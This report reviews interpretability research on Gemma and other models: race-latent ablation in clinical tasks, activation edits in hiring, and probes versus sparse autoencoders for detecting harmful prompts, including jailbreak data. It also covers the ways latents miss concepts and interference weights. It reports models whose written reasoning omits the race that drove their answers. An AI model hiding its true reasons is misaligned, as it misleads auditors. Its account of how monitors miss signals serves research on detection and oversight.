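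After steering, the 2B model described every patient as Black, and the 9B model did so in 78% of its outputs. The share of patients judged at risk of belligerence rose by 51 percentage points in the 2B model and 80 in the 9B model. Steering with latents for "white" made the 2B model describe 80% of patients as white and the 9B model 100%, but the share judged at risk fell by only 1 percentage point in the 2B model and rose by only 9 in the 9B model.

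The latent does more than correlate with race, since strengthening it changes both the race the model reports and its judgement of the patient. But the experiment can't distinguish a stereotype from a polysemantic latent. If the latent's direction combines Black identity with violence, adding it gives the model both signals, and the model would predict belligerence even if it had learned no stereotype. A latent that responds only to the term "African-American" would allow a better test, and the 2B model has a candidate whose description mentions only that term. If steering with that latent also raised the predicted risk, a stereotype would be the more likely explanation.

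The rises of 51 and 80 points also overstate how much race matters when nobody steers the model. Ahsan and Wallace used 100 other accounts to choose the α that gave the highest share of "Yes" answers relative to the text's perplexity, a measure of how poorly another model predicts the text. This is a reasonable way to test whether the latent can have an effect, but it favours large effects. The comparison with "white" is also imperfect because it uses latents from later layers. In the middle layers, the researchers found only latents that fire on any use of "white", including "white blood cell".

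None of the models' written reasoning mentioned race. In one example, the steered model described the patient as African American, answered "Yes", and justified the answer by citing stress, anxiety and medication for a mental health condition. The model wrote these reasons after its answer, so they couldn't have influenced the answer. An auditor who relied on them would have missed the researchers' only change, which was to the race-related latent.

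### Invented patients and realistic cases

To test whether removing the latent would make the models less biased, Ahsan and Wallace first asked the models to invent a short description of a patient with a given condition, including the patient's race. They generated 500 descriptions for each condition, then repeated this with the latent ablated. For comparison, they also left the latent alone and told the models to avoid demographics that only reflect stereotypes. The table gives the percentage of invented patients who were Black.

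| Condition | Model | Original | Anti-bias prompt | Latent ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History of cocaine abuse | 2B | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| Gestational hypertension | 2B | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids | 9B | 99% | 84% | 73% |

We can infer from the 88% figure, even without an SAE, that the association between cocaine and Black patients is in Gemma itself, because the request contained no hospital record and no hint of race.

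Ablation reduced the share of Black patients by an average of 34 points, compared with 18 for the prompt. But the task favors ablation, because the model has to write a word for race. If the latent promotes the word "Black", ablating the latent will make that word less common, whatever led the model to choose the word. An analyst could test this by ablating the latent and asking for patients with a condition that has no racial association. If the share of Black patients fell just as much, the ablation would be suppressing a word instead of correcting a stereotype.

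The other tasks were closer to clinical work. In three of them, the model read an account of a hospital stay and judged whether the patient was at risk of a condition. Each account had two versions that differed only in whether they described the patient as African-American or white. The fourth task used Q-Pain, a set of cases in which the patient should receive pain medication, and indicated race through names as well as descriptions. The racial gap is the logit difference between "Yes" and "No" for the Black version minus the same difference for the white version. A gap of 0.15 means the odds of "Yes" over "No" are 1.16 times as high for the Black version as for the white version, and a gap of 0.51 means they are 1.67 times as high.

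Ahsan and Wallace then ablated every latent in the middle layer whose description concerned race or ethnicity, seven in the 2B model and nine in the 9B model.

| Task | Model | Racial gap before ablation | Change in logit difference after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 2B | 0.15 | 0.8% |
| Gestational hypertension | 2B | 0.18 | 1.1% |
| Pain medication | 2B | 0.17 | 0.01% |
| Uterine fibroids | 9B | 0.51 | 2.9% |
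| Pain medication | 9B | −0.20 | 0.3% |

All five gaps were statistically significant. On pain medication, the smaller model favoured Black patients and the larger one favoured white patients.

The last column measures the change in the logit difference between "Yes" and "No", not the change in the racial gap. Suppose the logit difference is 10.15 for the Black version of a note and 10 for the white version. Ablation could remove the whole gap by lowering the first figure by only 1.5%, so the small percentages don't prove that the bias survived. The gaps after ablation are better evidence. In three of the five tests they didn't change. The gap for uterine fibroids fell by 0.05, about a tenth of its original size, and the gap for gestational hypertension fell by 0.03, about a sixth. Ablating race latents in five successive layers changed the logit differences by almost the same percentages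 as ablating them in one.

Prompting did better here. Telling the model not to make assumptions based on race significantly reduced the gap in four of the five tests. In the fifth, on cocaine abuse, it overcorrected and made the model much more likely to answer "Yes" for white patients. Like the keyword method for biographies, the prompt might suit someone who only wants fairer answers and checks the results for each task, but it wouldn't show an auditor where the bias comes from.

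### Where the bias might be

Ahsan and Wallace suggest that race may be fairly localised in simple tasks but "more dispersed and entangled with clinical concepts" in complex ones. After reading "African-American", for example, a model might give more weight to a patient's blood pressure, without any later layer using a separate variable for race. Ablating race latents wouldn't reverse that change, and ablating the latents for blood pressure would ruin the diagnosis. Ahsan and Wallace add that an SAE is of little use if someone must still work out whether an active clinical concept is a proxy for race. The physicians' near-random guesses about nursing notes suggest that people would find this difficult.

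Earlier work by the same group gives the idea some support. In *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) used activation patching, which doesn't depend on SAEs, and found that gender information was concentrated in the middle blocks of neurons while race information was more dispersed. But dispersed information isn't necessarily entangled, since race could have a separate direction in each place it appears.

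The researchers may also have ablated the wrong latents. They chose latents by description and didn't ablate one for family relationships, although it was among the probe's five most predictive latents in the 9B model. Family words carry information about race in these records. Adam and colleagues found "husband" in the notes of 64% of married white women but only 50% of married Black women. In the paired notes, however, only the stated race differs. An analyst could therefore compare each latent's activation on the two versions and ablate the latents that differ most and also affect the answer. These would include clinical latents that respond to race, whatever their labels.

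Some of the signal may lie outside the latents. Ahsan and Wallace studied the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2, but used SAEs that Google had trained on the base versions. Ablating latents doesn't affect anything that an SAE fails to reconstruct.

### Labels depend on the texts

Ahsan and Wallace couldn't rely on the descriptions of Gemma's latents on Neuronpedia, a public website. One latent in the 2B model was described as "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs", and its strongest examples were about replacing and changing parts. In the discharge summaries, it fired on aortic valve replacements, mitral valve replacements and tube changes. Another, supposedly about highway development, fired on "bypass" in passages about blood vessels.

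Neither latent has to be polysemantic. The first may represent replacing a part, which applies equally to cars and hearts, in which case the only problem is that its label is too narrow. The second may respond to the word "bypass" in either sense, like the neurons that fire for both meanings of "bank". An auditor who searched the public labels for anything medical would have missed both.

To get better labels, Ahsan and Wallace had another language model, Llama 3.1 70B, describe the latents from clinical text. For each latent, they gave it the ten passages with the highest activation and ten on which the latent was inactive. The vehicle latent's new label was medical procedures and replacements, often involving valves. But labels based on one hospital's notes can also be too narrow. Llama labeled one latent in the 9B model as being about Russian patients, but the researchers checked by hand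 and found that it responds to any ethnicity. The reason may be that Russian speakers are common in these notes, since "russian" was among the words that best identified white patients.

The new label for the 2B model's race latent mentioned only "African-American" ethnicity. It left out cocaine, gunshot wounds and jail, so an auditor who read just the labels would have missed the most troubling part of the finding.

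The same problem had appeared four years earlier in BERT, an older Google language model. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) treated each of the 768 numbers that the model's final layer produces for a sentence as a neuron. The Quora questions that activated neuron 221 most strongly were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, the sentences that activated it most began with a date. In novels, they described someone taking out an object such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. Each collection suggested a convincing label for the neuron that the other collections contradicted.

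Bolukbasi and colleagues showed annotators sets of ten sentences without revealing how they had chosen them. Two annotators both saw a pattern in 80% of the sets from neurons, compared with 14% of the sets of random sentences. But they also both saw one in 82% of the sets from random directions, though there is no particular reason to expect the model to use those directions. Across four collections of text, the neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each.

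This is partly because BERT places similar sentences close together and each collection occupies its own region of the activation space. The sentences furthest along any direction are therefore often close together and share a topic, even if the direction doesn't represent that topic. Annotators also sometimes see patterns that aren't there. Some directions were meaningful, though, since some words became steadily more or less common along the same neuron in all four collections.

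SAE latents are less prone to this problem than random directions, because training makes each one inactive on most inputs. But the advice to test a label on several collections of text still applies. All the patient notes that Ahsan and Wallace used came from one Boston hospital, so the race latent needs testing on notes from elsewhere.

### An intervention that worked in hiring

Removing race from a model's activations can work. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) asked language models whether to interview job candidates whose CVs differed only in signs of race or gender. When four open models were instructed not to discriminate, their interview rates differed by less than 2 percentage points between groups. Adding Meta's name, location and a description of its culture to the prompt widened the gaps despite the same instructions,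 to 11 points in one model. The models favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. The instructions that helped in the clinical tasks might also fail if a hospital added its own context to the prompt.

Karvonen and Marks then edited the models' activations. For each layer, they averaged the activations for prompts about Black people and for prompts about white people, took the difference, and rescaled it into a direction u of length 1. They did the same for gender. They also calculated b, the midpoint between the two groups' average positions along u. While the model read a CV, they replaced every activation v with

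v − (v·u − b)u

If one group averages 3 along the direction and the other averages 1, this edit moves every activation to 2 along that direction. Setting the position to zero instead badly damaged the Gemma 3 models, perhaps because their activations are unusually large.

The edit reduced the gaps to less than 1 point in most cases and less than 2.5 in all. When the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network, the models had favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges Howard and Morehouse over those from Georgetown and Emory. The edit removed most of this preference too, although its directions came from prompts that didn't mention colleges. This suggests that the models were responding to race and not just to the colleges' prestige.

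Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell by between 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B and 3.7 points for Gemma 3 12B. MMLU might not detect the kind of damage that the GKnow ablations did to models' handling of factual gender.

As in the clinical study, the models' written reasoning did not help detect the bias. Karvonen and Marks had commercial models write their reasoning before deciding, so the reasoning could have influenced the decision. They looked closely at 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the candidate's apparent race or gender changed, and found that its reasoning never acknowledged either.

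The hiring study succeeded with a different method on different models and tasks, so it doesn't show why ablating latents failed in the clinical study. One difference is that Karvonen and Marks edited every layer, whereas Ahsan and Wallace intervened only from the middle layer onwards. Editing from the first layer can remove the signal from "African-American" before it affects how the model represents the rest of a note.

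An auditor could test whether this matters by applying the hiring method to Gemma 2 and the paired clinical notes, first in every layer and then only from the middle onwards. If both versions removed the racial gap, race would still have a usable direction in the middle of the model, one that the labelled latents had not captured. If only the first version worked, race would probably have mixed with clinical concepts by the middle layers, as Ahsan and Wallace suspect. The auditor would also have to check that the diagnoses stayed as accurate, in case the direction for race overlaps with one for blood pressure.

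## Detecting harmful intent in Gemma: what sparse autoencoders leave out

Ablating the race latents in Gemma left most of the racial bias in its clinical answers, possibly because some of the signal lay outside those latents. In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind found clearer evidence that SAE latents miss information in Gemma's activations. Classifiers that read the raw activations detected prompts with a harmful purpose better than classifiers that read the latents. Partly because of this result, the team gave SAE research a lower priority. An SAE can lose a safety-relevant concept in several ways, most of which follow from its training objective.

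### What training an SAE rewards

As in the biography experiment, an SAE rebuilds an activation x from its latents' strengths fᵢ and directions vᵢ, plus a constant b:

x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x)vᵢ

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. Training minimised the average, over a large collection of text, of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)‖vᵢ‖

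The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a sparsity penalty with weight λ. Multiplying each strength by the length of its direction, ‖vᵢ‖, prevents the SAE from lowering the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions.

The objective therefore rewards an SAE for rebuilding activations accurately with little total latent activity. Researchers hope that the SAE will do this best by learning the model's own features. But the objective does not reward a latent for matching a human concept, or for being active every time its concept is present. Because it is an average, it also gives little weight to anything rare in the text.

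### The DeepMind test

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues chose to study harmful intent because people outside interpretability research also want to detect it. In the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, they compared linear probes, which take a weighted sum of all the numbers in an activation, with sparse SAE probes, which used the strengths of at most 50 latents.

The harmful training prompts came from HarmBench, a collection of dangerous requests, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. To make the task harder, the researchers added jailbreaks, text meant to get around a model's safety training. A harmful request kept its harmful label even if the jailbreak worked. The researchers also made some dangerous-sounding prompts harmless, for example by asking only how many words the text contained.

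The training set had 4,046 prompts, and the validation set had 1,014 similar ones. Another 3,850 prompts came from different sources, with new jailbreaks and new harmless tasks, such as repeating the text in capitals. Some of these were prompts that models often refuse by mistake.

Smith and colleagues expected the SAE probes to do better on the unfamiliar prompts. A linear probe has many weights, so it can fit accidental patterns in its training data. If harmful intent were a simple combination of concepts such as danger and violence, a probe limited to a few latents might use those concepts instead of the accidental patterns.

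The linear probe generalized better than the probes that used sparse autoencoder latents. It had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation prompts and about 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. No single latent could fit even the training data. Probes using five or more latents closed most of the gap, and those using about 20 fitted the training prompts well, but they lost more accuracy than the linear probe when the prompts changed.

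The SAEs were originally trained on general text, so the researchers trained them further on chat data. This closed only about half the gap.

Smith and colleagues aren't sure why the SAE probes did worse. Harmful intent may be a vague category that depends on many concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would have no single latent for it. The SAE may also have missed or distorted some of the relevant concepts. Or it may represent accidental patterns as well as relevant ones, in which case making a probe sparse wouldn't favor the relevant ones.

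The SAE did help the researchers find a flaw in the original data. One of the latents that best separated the two original datasets seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless prompts contained questions, so a probe could have done well by detecting punctuation. The researchers removed such differences before the main comparison, which probably helped the linear probe too.

The team decided to work less on SAEs partly because other groups had reported negative results when using them to detect concepts, remove knowledge and steer models. Smith and colleagues still expected SAEs to help researchers explore puzzling behaviour, but no longer expected them to transform interpretability.

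### Signal in the reconstruction error

A sparse probe can fail because it uses too few latents or because the SAE has discarded the signal. To test the second possibility, Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the reconstruction x̂, which combines all the latents. It scored only 0.0018 lower than the probe on x for familiar prompts, but 0.048 lower for unfamiliar ones. With an SAE trained further on chat data, the gap on unfamiliar prompts was 0.039.

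If these scores are AUROCs, like the team's other results, the probe on the original SAE's reconstruction had an AUROC of about 0.95 on unfamiliar prompts. This means it would rank a random harmless prompt above a random harmful one about 5% of the time, compared with 0.1% for the probe on raw activations. An auditor who checked the SAE only on familiar prompts would hardly have noticed the loss.

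An SAE with low reconstruction error can still lose a safety-relevant signal, because the error measures how much of the activations' total variance is missing, and the signal may account for very little of that variance. An SAE that explains 99% of the variance could discard a direction that accounts for 0.1% of it. The SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65%, which leaves much more room for missing signals.

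An auditor with labelled examples of a concept can train one probe on the activation x, another on its reconstruction x̂ and a third on the error x − x̂. If the third probe succeeds, the concept can be read from the part of the activation that the latents don't explain.

### Absorption

Sometimes an SAE has a latent for the right concept, but it doesn't activate on particular examples. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied this with the first letters of words, since the correct answer is always known. In an SAE for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, latent 6510 seems to mean "starts with S". It activates on most words that start with S, but on "short" a more specific latent, 1085, activates instead.

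To see why training produces this gap, suppose "starts with S" has the direction (1, 0) and the additional meaning of "short" has the direction (0, 1). The activation is then (1, 0) for "snake" and (1, 1) for "short". An SAE could learn either of these dictionaries:

| Dictionary | Active on "snake" | Active on "short" | Penalty for "snake" | Penalty for "short" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S = (1, 0), short = (0, 1) | S | S and short | 1 | 2 |
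| S = (1, 0), short = (1, 1) | S | short only | 1 | 1.41 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct both words perfectly. In the second, the "short" latent includes the fact that the word starts with S, so the S latent can stay at 0 for that word. The SAE computes the S latent's strength as ReLU(x₁ − x₂), which is 1 for "snake" and 0 for "short". The penalty for "short" is 1.41, the length of (1, 1).

Now suppose that 20% of words behave like "snake" and 5% are "short", which are the frequencies in one of Chanin and colleagues' toy experiments. The average penalty, before multiplying by λ, is

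- without absorption: 0.20 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.30
- with absorption: 0.20 × 1 + 0.05 × 1.41 = 0.27

Chanin and colleagues' proof leaves out the lengths of the directions, which lowers the second figure to 0.25. With or without the lengths, the SAE scores better on its objective with the less reliable S latent.

That latent now misses a fifth of the words that start with S. But every word that activates it starts with S, so an analyst who looks only at those words will see nothing wrong. To find the gap, the analyst needs a list of words that start with S, including some that don't activate the latent.

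The real latents fit this account. Latent 1085 points in the "starts with S" direction only about a fifth as much as latent 6510, but on "short" it is about five times as strong, so it contributes a similar amount of the S signal. Ablating it affected the model's ability to name the first letter of "short" far more than ablating any other latent. When the researchers first removed the part of 1085 that pointed in the S direction, ablating the rest had no significant effect.

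Absorption can also be partial. In a toy network where the strength of the general feature varied, its latent had a strength of 1.00 when the feature occurred alone but only 0.22 when a more specific feature was also present. A monitor that raised an alarm at 0.5 would miss the second case.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in SAEs with larger dictionaries or fewer active latents, so adding latents doesn't solve the problem. Their measure probably underestimates absorption, since it counts only cases where the general latent doesn't activate at all and a single other latent dominates.

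In a safety audit, the general latent might represent deception and the specific one falsified test results. If the specific latent has absorbed the general one, a monitor on the deception latent could miss the falsified results that worry the auditor. This example is hypothetical, and first letters are much simpler than deception. Smith and colleagues mention absorption as a known flaw of SAEs but did not test whether it explains their results on harmful intent.

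### Splitting

A larger dictionary may also split one concept across several latents. Templeton and colleagues found one latent for San Francisco in an SAE with about 1 million latents, two in an SAE with 4 million, and eleven in one with 34 million. In Gemma, Chanin and colleagues found separate latents for words starting with a capital "L" and words starting with a lower-case "l".

Splitting does less harm than absorption if the analyst finds all the pieces. Chanin and colleagues checked for splitting by training a probe on the best latent and then on the best two. The second latent made the probe for "L" much more accurate but hardly changed the probe for "N", which suggests that only "L" had split.

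An analyst who scores latents one at a time can still miss the concept. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) describes how splitting a concept across several latents dilutes their scores, because each latent accounts for only part of the concept's effect. Suppose a concept has an effect of 0.022 on the output and eleven latents share it equally. Each has an effect of 0.002, so a circuit that includes only latents above 0.01 will contain none of them.

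In the DeepMind result, one latent detected harmful intent poorly and a group did much better. This could be an example of splitting, but we would see the same result if harmful intent were a mixture of several concepts, each with its own latent. To tell these apart, an analyst could check whether the latents in the group respond to different kinds of harmful request or to different properties that many harmful requests share.

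Large dictionaries can also create false matches. In experiments on image models, *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) found that even an untrained SAE seemed to match more human concepts as its dictionary grew from 128 to 4,096 latents, because the best match improves by chance when there are more latents to choose from. An auditor who finds a promising latent for harmful intent should therefore compare its accuracy with that of the best latent from an untrained SAE of the same size.

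### Rare concepts

SAEs fail to learn latents for some concepts. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them in their largest SAE. For each borough, a person judged whether the description of any of the five most active latents specifically indicated that borough.

How often a concept appears in text explains much of the difference. For chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, the researchers compared how often each name appeared with whether the SAE had a latent for it. An SAE with N latents in use had about an even chance of including a concept that occurred slightly less than once in N tokens (words or word fragments). The largest SAE had 34 million latents, but about 65% of them were inactive throughout a sample of 10 million tokens, which left about 12 million in use. It therefore probably lacked a latent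 for a concept much rarer than 1 in 12 million tokens.

By the same rule, a dictionary would need about a billion active latents to represent a concept that occurs once in a billion fragments. If 65% of its latents were again inactive, it would need almost 3 billion in total. Many behaviours that matter to auditors could be this rare in ordinary text.

In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) tried to avoid this drawback with specialised SAEs. They started with a few examples of text on a subject, searched a large collection for similar passages, and trained an existing SAE further on those passages. A concept that is rare overall may be common in the selected text, so the SAE is more likely to learn a latent for it. On physics papers, the specialised SAE represented more of the rare terms than an SAE given the same amount of further training on general text.

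They also tested a training objective that pays more attention to the worst-reconstructed passages. For N passages with losses L₁ to L_N, it replaces the average loss with

(1/t) log((1/N) Σᵢ exp(tLᵢ))

If three passages have a loss of 1 and a fourth has a loss of 5, the average is 2. With t = 1, the new objective is 3.67, and it approaches 5 as t grows, so a single passage with a high loss can dominate. Using this objective further improved the coverage of rare terms. In a separate test on a very small model, it slightly raised the average error. The latents also became broader, which helps with detection but makes editing them less precise.

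Without this new objective, the specialised SAEs also improved on SHIFT in the biography experiment. Muhamed and colleagues used five biographies to find 8 million words and word fragments of similar text. Ablating latents from the resulting SAEs gave a worst-group accuracy of 88.5%, up from 76.0% with general SAEs. Retraining the classifier almost eliminated the difference, giving 89.5% with the specialised SAEs and 89.0% with the general ones.

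Even the larger gain may not come entirely from better latents. The results for the general SAEs are identical to those in the original SHIFT study, where a person chose the latents. Muhamed and colleagues instead chose theirs using data that separated gender from profession, and picked the number of latents that worked best.

Another experiment shows the effect of missing latents more directly. When Muhamed and colleagues kept only an eighth of the general SAEs' latents, worst-group accuracy without retraining was 48.6%. Specialised training raised it to 78.8% with the same number of latents. So a small dictionary can work well if it covers the right subject, but someone has to know which subject that is and supply examples. Specialised training therefore helps an auditor who suspects a gender bias more than one who has no idea what might be wrong.

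### What a missing latent proves

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a model represents some concept, then searches an SAE's dictionary and finds no latent for it. If the SAE has latents for 60% of the concepts that the model represents, as with the London boroughs, the auditor's probability should fall to 29%. If it has latents for only 5% of concepts this rare, the probability should fall only to 49%.

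The model can also use a concept that has no latent of its own by combining other latents. For example, Templeton and colleagues note that a latent for large non-capital cities and another for places in New York State would together identify New York City. Different random seeds can also give an SAE different latents, so a concept missing from one dictionary may appear in another. Barez and colleagues list this instability among the method's failures.

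A linear probe is a useful second check, but its success doesn't prove that the model has a single feature for the concept. The probe for harmful intent may have combined many features that Gemma uses separately. To show that Gemma uses the probe's direction, an auditor would have to change the activations along that direction and test whether the output changes, taking the same precautions against misleading patches as with the indirect-object circuit.

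Even reliable evidence that a concept is absent from a model might not rule out the behavior the concept describes. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that someone can be sycophantic without thinking about sycophancy, or even having the concept. A model could likewise flatter its users because of a learned habit of agreeing with them.

### Known and unknown concepts

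The DeepMind test covered one concept, so its result could have been bad luck. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) compared SAE probes with simpler methods on more than 100 datasets. The SAE probes won on some datasets, but the paper reports no consistent benefit from adding them to a collection of other probes. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the study, the researchers recall that several promising results for SAEs disappeared once they found a strong baseline.

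Smith and colleagues mention an exception, a study of prompts about misusing biology in which SAE probes did slightly better, apparently because they combined information from the whole prompt more effectively. They also mention a study of deceptive behaviour in which linear probes did better.

Work from 2026 has mostly strengthened the case for linear probes, though it also shows that the near-perfect DeepMind scores overstated how well probes perform. *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) reports AUROCs above 0.9 for detecting harmful intent, including on held-out evaluations. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that probes trained on base models in four families worked about as well on two later versions of each model. Further training had rotated the relevant direction by up to 35 degrees, but a signal rotated by 35 degrees keeps 82%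 of its strength along the original direction.

On an independent set of prompts, however, the same probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful. A threshold chosen on one dataset also didn't work on another. AUROC can hide this second problem because it doesn't depend on a threshold, but a monitor needs one. Developers still find probes attractive because they take little compute to run and are easy to retrain. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) describes how Anthropic combines them with separate classifiers to block jailbreaks.

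A shortage of labelled examples may not be a reason to prefer SAE probes. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, found that several kinds of probe can learn from one to ten examples of the behaviour if the training data also includes many examples without it. Compared with training on equal numbers of both, adding more examples without the behaviour raised the best probes' average AUROC by 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for dishonest answers.

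Tyagi and Heimersheim also tried SAEs with about 16,000 and 262,000 latents on the spam task, and the larger one did worse. The larger SAE also had fewer latents active at a time, so its size may not be the reason. Spam is an easy concept for a modern model, as they acknowledge, and a hidden objective could be much harder to detect from so few examples.

Researchers still use SAE probes. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trains one on 900 harmful and 900 harmless prompts. Newer SAE designs may fix some of the faults. Smith and colleagues single out Matryoshka SAEs, which seem to reduce absorption substantially. These SAEs contain nested dictionaries, each of which has to reconstruct the activation by itself. The smallest may have no room for a latent for "short", so its "starts with S" latent has to be active on that word. But reducing one fault may not produce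 a better detector. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* warns that even a lower reconstruction error may be a poor guide to an SAE's usefulness.

*Position* (2025) offers the main defence of SAEs. It accepts many of the negative results but argues that they concern concepts the researchers already knew, whereas the strength of SAEs is in discovering unknown ones. A linear probe needs labelled examples, so someone has to decide first what to look for. An auditor who browses the latents of an SAE, which is trained without labels, may find a bias that nobody suspected.

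The question-mark latent is a small example of such a discovery. Kantamneni and colleagues object that simpler methods can find similar flaws in datasets, for instance by looking at the texts that score highest on a linear probe. This can reveal that a detector relies on punctuation, but the probe requires two labelled groups of examples, so an auditor must already have a behaviour in mind.

For a concept that an auditor can name and illustrate, a linear probe is therefore the better first choice, and an SAE is worth the extra work only if it outperforms the probe. It is still unclear whether SAEs are worth using to discover unknown problems. Missing latents matter there too, because an auditor can't come across a concept that the dictionary leaves out. Blind audits, in which investigators don't know what is wrong with the model, test this use more directly than any detection benchmark.

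## Reading circuits from weights: a one-layer language model and models trained to be sparse

Even an SAE with no missing latents would give an auditor only the parts of a circuit. The connections between them come from the model's weights. Weights have the advantage of being the same for every input, whereas a circuit found by patching may hold only for the prompts tested. An auditor who could read every weight might be able to show that nothing in a model connects an applicant's gender to a score. But many of the connections this auditor would find, including some of the largest, have no useful function.

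### Why good features are not enough

Features in a transformer affect one another through the residual stream, which probably has far fewer dimensions than the model has features. Suppose source feature i has strength aᵢ and adds aᵢwᵢ to the stream, and a target feature takes the dot product of the stream with its read vector r. The target receives

r·(Σᵢ aᵢwᵢ) = Σᵢ (r·wᵢ)aᵢ

so the virtual weight from source i is r·wᵢ. If the target needs only source 1, and all vectors have length 1, the obvious choice is r = w₁, which gives

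r·w₁ = 1 and r·w₂ = w₁·w₂

The second weight is zero only if the two write vectors are at right angles. A different read vector could give source 2 a weight of zero, but when there are more sources than dimensions, one read vector generally can't do this for all the unwanted sources.

These accidental weights can be larger than useful ones. If 4,096 sources and 4,096 targets have random directions in 256 dimensions, a typical virtual weight is about 0.06, but the largest from each source is about 0.2. If a source also has one useful connection with a weight of 0.1, roughly 200 accidental weights from the same source will be larger. Trained directions aren't random, so this calculation only gives a sense of scale.

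Olah and colleagues demonstrated the problem in 2025 with the toy network that rebuilds its input as ReLU(WᵀWx + b). They treated WᵀW as a table of virtual weights from each feature to each output. Ideally, every feature would connect only to itself, but with 100 features in 20 dimensions, many of the other 9,900 weights, called interference weights, can't be zero. When they trained a second copy from a different random seed, the useful weights were clearly positive in both copies, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. Auditors usually can't make this comparison, because they don't have a second copy of the model.

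Interference weights can't always be identified by their size. In a more complicated toy network, with 128 features in 16 dimensions and random connections to learn, the useful weights and the interference weights overlapped in size. Olah and colleagues therefore considered other ways to tell them apart. One is to compare each weight with the corresponding weight in an ideal network that has room for every feature. Another is to ablate the weight and see whether the loss rises, which doesn't require knowing the ideal network.

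### The largest weight from "IN"

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, applied the ablation test to a one-layer transformer trained on ordinary text and code. The model has four attention heads, 1,024 neurons and a 256-dimensional residual stream. Because neurons are often polysemantic, the researchers replaced the block of neurons with a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that predicts the block's output from its input, using 4,096 latents.

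They then multiplied the matrices along every path between the tokens, positions, latents and output logits, which turned the model's 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million virtual weights. The direct paths from each of the 4,096 tokens to each possible next token account for about 17 million of these. Those 17 million depend on only 2.1 million numbers, so training can't adjust each virtual weight separately.

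The model can complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", whose last two tokens are "IN" and "E". But the largest direct weight from "IN" to a next token promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so this weight can only make predictions worse. If training could have set the weight independently, making it large would not have reduced the loss. The likely cause is that "IN" and "utions" share dimensions with other tokens whose directions are useful for prediction.

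The model still gets the word right because the other paths outweigh this error. None of the paths ranks "E" first. The attention path scores "ely" highest, the neurons score "ATION" highest, and the direct path, including the effect of the token's position, scores "Mrs" highest. The model predicts "E" because it scores fairly high on all three. An auditor who read only the strongest connection on each path would get three wrong accounts of what the model does here.

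### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues use two measures to find out which weights matter. A weight's effectiveness is how much the model's output probabilities depend on it. More precisely, it is an estimate of the average KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions, between the outputs with and without the weight. For a weight w that acts directly on a token's logit, the formula is

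effectiveness = ½w² × average of s²p(1 − p)

where s is the strength of the source and p is the probability that the model gives to the token. A large weight can have a low effectiveness if its source is seldom active or if the token is very unlikely whenever the source is active.

A weight's helpfulness is the average increase in the loss when an analyst removes the weight. For the same kind of weight, the increase on one prediction is

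log(1 − p(1 − e^(−sw))) + sw

where the final sw counts only if the token is the correct answer. Helpfulness is positive if the weight improves predictions on average and negative if it makes them worse.

The table compares two invented weights on inputs where the source has a strength of 1.

| | Weight to an unlikely token | Weight to a likely token |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the weight | 3 | 1 |
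| Model's probability for the token | 0.001% | 30% |
| How often the token is correct | Never | 30% of the time |
| Effectiveness | 0.000045 | 0.105 |
| Helpfulness | −0.0000095 | 0.090 |

The first weight is three times as large but more than 2,000 times less effective. It is also harmful, but only slightly, since the model is very unlikely to predict the token. "utions" is an example. Its weight is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN".

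The second weight helps on average, even though removing it would improve most predictions. The loss would fall by 0.21 in the 70% of cases where another token is correct, but rise by 0.79 in the other 30%. Because a typical weight helps on some tokens and hurts on others, finding out which effect is larger takes a lot of text. Turner and colleagues used a billion tokens for each weight in their random samples.

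Sorting the weights from "IN" by effectiveness puts "T" first and "E" second, followed by other plausible continuations in capitals. Sometimes sorting makes little difference. For example, the largest weights of one latent that responds to Chinese text already promote parts of Chinese characters.

Sorting by effectiveness works less well for a latent that responds to the ends of words in European languages, especially French. The latent's largest weights point to tokens in Arabic script. Sorting moves these down the list, but some of the most harmful weights remain among the helpful ones. Effectiveness measures how much a weight changes the output, but not whether the change is an improvement.

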